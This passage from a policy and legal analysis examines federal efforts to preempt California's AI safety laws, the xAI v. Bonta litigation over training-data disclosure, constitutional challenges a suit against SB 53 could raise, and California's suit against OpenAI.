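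This is a strong reply to the FCC but a weaker one to the order itself, which mainly tells agencies to sue states and withhold money. The order's supporters also accept that they need Congress, and the current disagreement is over what Congress should pass. Collin McCune, the chief lobbyist of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, praised Trump for creating space "while Congress finishes the job". Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, concluded in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that preemption will take a bipartisan compromise.

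### The missing federal rules

For most of 2025, the state's best argument was that Washington wanted to remove state laws and put nothing in their place. The attorneys general called this "irresponsible" in their May letter, quoted in KSL's *AI regulation ban meets opposition from state attorneys general*. Wiener said in February 2026 that it was "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do nothing either. The same week, he called the attempts to revive the moratorium and tie broadband money to state AI laws "shameful", according to Route Fifty's *California senator dings 'ham handed' approach to AI preemption* (2026).

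Obernolte's FRONTIER Act is the most serious answer. He says it will give developers "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). The bill has stricter requirements on outside audits for large developers than SB 53, under which they only have to describe how they use outside evaluators. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat from San Diego, supports it as a targeted bill with uniform standards (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

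The complaint that Congress offers nothing is therefore a fair objection to the moratorium and the order, but not to this bill. Bonta's narrower worry about the future still applies. States can usually amend a law faster than Congress can, and a federal standard that is adequate in 2027 may be out of date by 2029, when the states would be unable to add to it. Given how quickly California has come to regard SB 53 as inadequate, I think this is the strongest argument the state has left.

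### Fifty sets of rules

In Trump's version of the patchwork complaint, AI companies need "a central source of approval" and cannot go to "California, New York and various other places" for it (Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Order Sets Up Fight Over State Laws*). This misdescribes the four California laws, none of which requires a company to get the state's approval before releasing a model. An earlier draft of the order more accurately called SB 53 a "burdensome disclosure and reporting law" (quoted in The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*).

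The burden on companies is tracking and satisfying rules that differ in their details. For example, New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while SB 53 usually gives them 15 days. A company can comply with both by meeting the shorter deadline, but it still needs lawyers to compare the definitions and file two reports.

In a June 2025 letter summarized in Fox Rothschild's *Six State Attorney Generals Object to Proposed AI Enforcement Moratorium* (2025), Bonta and five other attorneys general called fears of a patchwork overstated because states work together and build on one another's laws. There is some evidence for this, since the Governor of California (2026) announced in May 2026 that other states had modeled laws on SB 53. But copying reduces the differences between state laws without removing them, and McNerney, who opposed the order, said he understood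 why state-by-state regulation would burden companies.

SB 53's main duties fall on a handful of large companies that can afford the legal costs. The other three laws also apply to small firms, so the argument that regulation burdens start-ups is strongest against those laws. The FRONTIER Act would preempt much of SB 53 but leave the other three in place, so it would do little for the start-ups that Trump cited when he signed the order.

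### Growth under regulation and competition with China

Newsom and Bonta point to California's AI industry as proof that regulation and growth can coexist. Newsom counted 33 of the world's top 50 private AI companies in the state, while Bonta counted 32 in his letter. Newsom also cited figures from Carta, a firm that manages start-ups' ownership records, showing that Bay Area start-ups received 51% of US AI start-up funding on its platform between mid-2024 and mid-2025.

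These figures are weaker evidence than the officials suggest. They predate January 2026, when SB 53, AB 2013 and SB 243 took effect, so they show growth under California's older privacy and consumer laws. Location is also a poor measure of the AI laws' burden, because the laws generally apply to companies that serve Californians, wherever they are based, and a firm gains little by moving to Texas. Silicon Valley's lead in talent and capital is decades old, so the industry might have grown as fast or faster without the rules. The figures are still evidence against the prediction that regulation would drive AI companies out of the state.

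Opponents argue that state rules slow American companies while Chinese ones catch up. McCune wrote that the country's "standing in the global AI race" depends on Congress acting, and CalMatters' *Trump's new order against AI regulation hits California especially hard* reported that his firm had urged Trump to restrict state regulation. The New Republic replied that the White House cannot consistently invoke the race with China while loosening controls on selling China advanced chips. That charge is fair, but it does not show that state laws are harmless. Settling the matter would require measuring how much a law such as SB 53 delays or weakens American models. Publishing a safety plan seems unlikely to delay a frontier developer much, but California has also begun to propose limits on development, which could cause much longer delays.

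### California's new orders and proposals

In March 2026, before the federal government had settled the question of preemption, Newsom ordered stronger standards for companies that sell AI to the state (Governor of California's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026)). The order was relatively safe from preemption because the White House's own recommendations leave states in control of how they use AI.

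His September 18 order went further, telling state agencies to develop AI safety rules. It came two years after he vetoed SB 1047, as Kuang (2026) noted in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. The order also convened experts to recommend changes to the state's safety laws and sped up two newly signed ones: SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

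Newsom's September 30 order only declares that California will call artificial intelligence "Artificial Intelligence". The announcement's headline said he had signed an order "declaring the obvious", and he added that super intelligence was "clearly not coming from the White House". The bills he signed that day were more substantive. According to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), they bar employers from relying only on AI to fire or discipline workers and require gene synthesis companies to check who their customers are.

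On November 18 Newsom released the experts' recommendations, set out in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would give California powers that SB 53 lacks:

- to set baseline safety standards, with independent testing during training, development and deployment
- to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency
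- to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input

Most of this needs legislation. Newsom called the plan "a template for how we should be doing it federally", in remarks reported in Rubio-Licht's *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (2026). He also has a political reason to want a national model. Politico reported that he is preparing for a likely presidential run, as quoted in Political Wire's *Newsom Proposes AI Rules as 'Template' for Washington* (2026).

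Senator Josh Becker followed on December 4 with what he called "AI pacing legislation". In his announcement, *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, he promises transparency, accountability and safeguards against "rapidly escalating AI capabilities" but gives no detailed terms.

These proposals strengthen California's claim that it is dealing with dangers Congress has neglected, but they weaken its claim that state laws are modest and easy to comply with. If California ordered a developer to shut down a model, people in every other state could lose it too, and a cap on AI self-improvement would limit research whose results the whole country uses. The objection that one state is setting national policy is therefore much stronger against these powers than against SB 53. It would hold even if no other state passed an AI law, so California cannot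 answer it by pointing out that states copy one another's laws.

The FRONTIER Act is an awkward remedy for this. Its preemption clause would cover the independent verification and incident reporting that Newsom proposes. Shutdown orders and caps on self-improvement appear to fall outside the clause's three areas, although a developer could argue that a state shutdown power conflicts with the Commerce Secretary's power to suspend models.

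### Who takes office in January 2027

Newsom leaves office in January, so the November plan depends on his successor, Xavier Becerra. In a statement in *What they are saying* (Governor of California, 2026), Becerra said California had the country's first frontier AI safety law but "does not yet have the strongest". He promised to work quickly with the Legislature on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". The change of governor is therefore unlikely to soften the state's position.

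The attorney general's office was also on the November ballot, and Bonta had said he would seek another term. Whoever holds the office from January will decide when to sue over federal action and how to defend the state's laws.

Wiener defeated Connie Chan, a San Francisco supervisor, in the race for the congressional seat that Nancy Pelosi vacates in January (Torrez and Seldon, 2026, *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*). His state Senate term runs until 2028, so a special election will fill the rest of it. His campaign received more than $3 million from Public First Action, a group that favors AI regulation and gets substantial funding from Anthropic. His opponents criticized the money, which also shows that AI companies do not all want the same thing from Washington.

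In early December Wiener called for "very strong action" on AI in the new Congress (Lotz 2026, *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*). He supports mandatory testing, audits and a kill switch, and wants a seat on a select committee on AI if Democrats create one. He says he is "cautiously optimistic" that Congress will act. If a bill like the FRONTIER Act reaches the House floor, he will have to vote on whether to preempt much of the law he wrote.

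## The laws in court

The main legal challenge to the four California laws came from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI. On December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, xAI sued Bonta in federal court to stop him from enforcing that law. The first ruling went against xAI, which has appealed. The appeals court's reasoning about disclosure laws could affect SB 53 more than anything the Justice Department has done so far.

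### xAI v. Bonta

The day after suing, xAI posted a short summary of its training data that it said revealed no trade secrets. California argued that the company had no standing to sue because it faced no real injury from the law. Judge Jesus Bernal disagreed because the state would not rule out enforcing the law against xAI, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The company could reasonably fear that the state would find its summary inadequate.

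xAI made three constitutional claims. The first relies on the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property of this kind. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argued that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets that lose their value once rivals can read about them. The company began investing in its data in early 2023, a year before a legislator introduced AB 2013, and said it had expected the law to go on protecting its secrets.

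California answered that AB 2013 does not require companies to disclose trade secrets, as quoted in MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026). Bernal did not need to decide whether that was true, because xAI had not identified a secret. xAI acknowledged in its complaint that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use", and it did not allege that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quoted the judge's criticism of "generalizations and hypotheticals". A company can fix this weakness by asking to show a judge the details under seal.

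The second claim, that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment by compelling speech, turns on which of three tests applies:

- *Strict scrutiny*, the usual test for compelled speech, requires the state to show a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it. Few laws survive.
- *Intermediate scrutiny*, from *Central Hudson* (1980), applies to much commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.
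- The *Zauderer* test, from a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, applies to purely factual and uncontroversial information about a product or service. The requirement must be reasonably related to a legitimate state interest, and neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome.

xAI wanted strict scrutiny. It said the law dictated what developers must say and was an indirect attempt to change the viewpoints its models express, since it was meant to expose data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". Bernal found that this phrase came from the California Labor Federation, which had lobbied for the bill, and that nothing in the statute showed such a purpose. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between competing products. He then applied *Central Hudson*, reasoning that the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about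 misleading advertising, according to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

The state won under that easier test, but Bernal still saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually prevail. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suppose no consumer could use the information, but evidence might show that the summaries are of little use or that the law demands more than it needs to.

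xAI says customers judge a model by how it performs, so only rivals would benefit from knowing what went into it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief supporting California with 28 scholars and civil society groups, compares the summaries to ingredient labels. Parents, for example, may want to know whether a chatbot's training data included sexual images of children. The comparison is less persuasive when the label is vague. OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data. A summary that general gives away few secrets, but it also tells consumers little, so the state's answer to the takings claim makes its First Amendment defense somewhat harder.

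The third claim was that AB 2013 is too vague to obey, because it does not define "dataset" or say how detailed a "high-level summary" must be. Bernal noted that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint. He also thought the law's list of twelve topics to cover gave enough guidance, even though it is not exhaustive.

On March 4, 2026, Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement against the company while the case went on. To get one, xAI had to show that it was likely to win, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favored it. Bernal found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and he did not consider the other requirements. AB 2013 remains in force, but Bernal has not decided whether it is constitutional, and xAI could still win with better evidence.

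### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Its opening brief in May called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. Bonta's brief of July 15 described the summaries as "classic commercial speech", in a passage quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). California also has the support of a leading free speech group. In Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the group argues that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that give people accurate information about products.

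The judges heard the case on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The question is hard for the state because a buyer might find almost any fact about a product useful. The court had not ruled by November 28. Bernal has paused the case in his own court until it rules, so neither side is currently building the factual record he found lacking.

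The Ninth Circuit could agree that xAI has not yet proved enough, which would settle little for anyone else. A ruling that strict scrutiny applies would be far more serious. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that lawyers fear such a ruling could endanger SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. The title somewhat overstates the danger. The article quotes two supporters of the state's position who expect California to win, and a victory for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten other laws much less.

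The Supreme Court may also intervene. Bernal relied heavily on *PhRMA v. Stolfi*, a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision that upheld an Oregon law requiring drug makers to report information about their prices. The drug makers have asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, as *PhRMA v. O'Day*. They ask whether intermediate scrutiny is enough for such reporting laws and whether companies in highly regulated industries can expect to keep their trade secrets (SCOTUSblog, *PhRMA v. O'Day*, 2026). In June the justices asked the federal government for its views (Scherer, *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions*, 2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which favors limits on regulation, considers mandatory disclosure to be compelled speech that can also amount to a taking of property. If the Supreme Court adopted that view, California would lose much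 of the precedent it now depends on.

### The Justice Department in Colorado

The Justice Department made its first major move in Colorado. In April 2026 xAI sued over the state's algorithmic discrimination law, SB 24-205, which Trump had singled out in the December 2025 order. The company said the law imposed "onerous, nationwide requirements", according to News From The States' *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law*. The Justice Department joined the suit later that month, and Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026) lists both as challengers.

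The department argued that SB 24-205 violated equal protection, the Fourteenth Amendment's limit on treating people differently by race or sex. The law required companies to use reasonable care to prevent AI systems from discriminating, including through unintended differences in outcomes between groups, but exempted uses meant to increase diversity. The department argued that this combination pushes companies to discriminate to even out the results. The obvious reply is that civil rights laws have long covered unintended disparities, and that requiring reasonable care does not impose a quota.

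Colorado replaced the law in May with a narrower one due to take effect in January 2027. Courts normally dismiss challenges to repealed provisions as moot, so xAI and the department would need claims that apply to the new law.

The Colorado argument does not apply well to California. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the Attorney General join private suits alleging a denial of equal protection on grounds such as race or sex. SB 53 does not deal with discrimination, and the other three laws offer no obvious basis for an equal protection claim. As of early December 2026, the Justice Department appears not to have sued over any California AI law or filed in a case about one.

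### How a suit against SB 53 would run

The AI Litigation Task Force could sue California directly, arguing that federal law overrides SB 53. It would be in a weaker position to argue that the law compels speech, because the speech rights belong to developers. The best plaintiff for that claim would be a frontier developer, perhaps with the Justice Department's support. Anthropic endorsed the bill before Newsom signed it, but only one of the other developers would need to sue.

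#### Interstate commerce

The dormant Commerce Clause is the court-made rule that states may not discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it unduly, even where Congress has not acted. SB 53 does not discriminate, since many of the companies it regulates are Californian. A challenger would have to rely on the law's effects in other states.

*National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) makes it difficult to challenge California's AI laws on the ground that they regulate business outside the state. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures, and nearly all the pork sold in the state came from elsewhere. The producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms across the country. The Supreme Court held that a law does not violate the Constitution merely because it changes how businesses operate in other states.

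The decision still lets challengers use an older test, from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a court can strike down a law whose burden on commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. Five justices in *Ross* thought the pork producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. One of them, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, still voted against the producers because she did not think judges could weigh that burden against the law's moral benefits.

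A challenger would argue that SB 53 imposes a national burden, because a company manages catastrophic risks the same way everywhere and cannot adopt a separate approach for California. It could add that the act defines a frontier developer by computing power alone, so a literal reading covers a Texas company that has never offered a model to anyone in California. The Court in *Ross* did not approve laws that directly regulate businesses with no connection to the state. California would ask the court to read the act as applying only to developers that do business there, which would still cover every company likely to sue. Publishing a safety plan costs a frontier developer very little compared with training a model, and preventing mass deaths is a more important local benefit than the treatment of pigs, which was at issue in *Ross*. California would probably win this part of the case.

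#### Compelled speech

SB 53 is more vulnerable under the First Amendment, and the most worrying precedent for California is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California's AB 587 required large social media companies to report to the Attorney General whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about such content. A district judge refused a preliminary injunction, as Bernal did for xAI, but the Ninth Circuit reversed. It held that the reports were probably not commercial speech, because they made companies give their views on controversial subjects, and that the law would probably fail strict scrutiny.

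A challenger would say SB 53 does the same. Judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon is partly a matter of prediction, and experts disagree about how likely such disasters are. A company that thinks these risks are exaggerated must still publish a framework for dealing with them. The challenger could also cite the Ninth Circuit's treatment of SB 261, a California law requiring large companies to report their climate-related financial risks. In November 2025 the court blocked enforcement of that law during an appeal but left a companion law, SB 253, in effect, according to White & Case's *California climate disclosure laws*. At the later hearing, the judges asked partly about how controversial SB 261's disclosures might be.

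California would reply that SB 53 requires companies to describe their own products and practices, whereas AB 587 required opinions about other people's speech. A developer can state in its framework that it considers catastrophe very unlikely, as long as it accurately describes what it does. The state would compare the framework to the safety information that makers of drugs and chemicals must already provide.

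A court might well treat the act's parts differently. The case for applying the *Zauderer* test is strongest for the basic facts in a transparency report, such as a model's intended uses, because they resemble a product label. Incident reports and confidential risk summaries go to a state agency, so a court following *Stolfi* would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to them. The requirement to publish a framework is the most vulnerable to challenge, because it makes a company explain to the public how it judges a disputed danger. The whistleblower protections would survive a ruling against the disclosure requirements.

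SB 53 is better protected than AB 2013 against a takings claim. As the Institute for Law & AI points out, SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, and AB 2013 has no such provision.

#### Preemption without an AI statute

Older federal laws can displace a state AI law even though Congress has passed no general AI law. In August 2025 a federal judge ruled for X in its challenge to AB 2655, a California law that would have made large platforms remove or label certain election deepfakes. X relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. California appealed, and X filed its answering brief in March, according to its law firm (Cahill, 2026).

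Section 230 is not much help in challenging SB 53, because that law makes developers describe their own models and does not hold them liable for users' posts. It could be more useful against the duties that SB 942 places on social media platforms from 2027. A company can easily obey both SB 53 and the Federal Trade Commission Act, since the Act forbids deceiving consumers and SB 53 itself forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

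The best remaining argument for preemption is based on foreign affairs. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required insurers to disclose policies they had sold in Europe around the time of the Holocaust. The law interfered with the president's diplomacy, although no federal statute forbade it. The Justice Department could argue that SB 53 similarly interferes with a national policy of staying ahead of China in AI. The comparison is weak because the president in *Garamendi* had made agreements with foreign governments about the insurance claims, while the December 2025 order instructs federal agencies. The Court has also since described *Garamendi* narrowly. Under current law, the preemption claim against SB 53 would probably fail.

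#### Conditions on federal money

The federal government could avoid these problems by paying states to give up their laws. Under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), Congress may attach conditions to grants if the conditions are clearly stated, relate to the purpose of the money, do not require anything unconstitutional and are not coercive. In *Dole* the Court allowed Congress to withhold 5% of some highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) it barred Congress from threatening to withhold all of a state's Medicaid funding, which could exceed a tenth of the state's budget, if the state refused to expand the program.

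California would have difficulty arguing that the condition on broadband money is coercive, because even its entire BEAD allocation is less than 1% of the state's annual budget, and the condition applies to only part of that allocation. Its better argument is that Congress never set the condition. When Congress created the program in 2021, it did not tell states that they could lose funding over their AI laws, and in 2025 the Senate voted to remove a provision that would have imposed such a condition. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the first Trump administration could not withhold grants from cities over their immigration policies without authority from Congress.

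The administration's best reply is that Congress gave the Commerce Department discretion over how states spend their BEAD money, and that AI services depend on broadband. That might justify declining to fund a particular state project, but it is a much weaker reason for making a state suspend an unrelated safety law. For other grants, the answer depends on each program's statute, and California would probably lose where Congress has given an agency broad discretion and the grant concerns AI itself.

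### Enforcement and the suit against OpenAI

Bonta does not appear to have brought a public case under SB 53 since it took effect in January 2026, though at least one company has been accused of violating it. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards promised in the company's framework. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the group had misread an ambiguous passage. The dispute shows how hard SB 53 is to enforce when a company's framework is loosely worded.

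Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, after a July incident involving the company's AI. He relied on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which are older and more general than the state's AI laws.

The Unfair Competition Law covers unfair and fraudulent business practices as well as violations of other statutes, so the state can sue even if no AI statute prohibits what a company did. Courts can order the company to stop, and penalties can be very large if a court counts many violations. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a related one over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

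A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as health or safety. The usual remedy is abatement, which requires the defendant to remove the danger or pay for its removal. California counties and cities used this theory to make former lead paint manufacturers pay to clean up old houses. Whether it applies to AI is less certain. The paint makers had promoted a product they knew to be poisonous, and an AI developer could argue that a system's unexpected act is different. In 2021, the Oklahoma Supreme Court refused to extend nuisance law to the marketing of opioids, partly because it did not want judges to take over regulating products.

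General laws like these could survive a federal bar on AI rules because they apply equally to a paint maker, a bank and an AI company. Both the 2025 moratorium and the FRONTIER Act made exceptions for such laws. If Congress preempted SB 53, suits like this one could become the state's main way of holding developers responsible for harm.

Whether California can still sue AI companies under its Unfair Competition Law depends on how Congress words a preemption clause. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that states could not use their general consumer protection laws against misleading airfare advertisements, because Congress had preempted anything "relating to" airline prices. A similarly broad clause about AI models could block suits under the Unfair Competition Law. Even with a savings clause, OpenAI could argue that a court order requiring particular safeguards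 in its models is in effect an AI regulation. California would have a stronger case if it sought penalties for harm already done than if it asked a judge to dictate how the company builds its next model.
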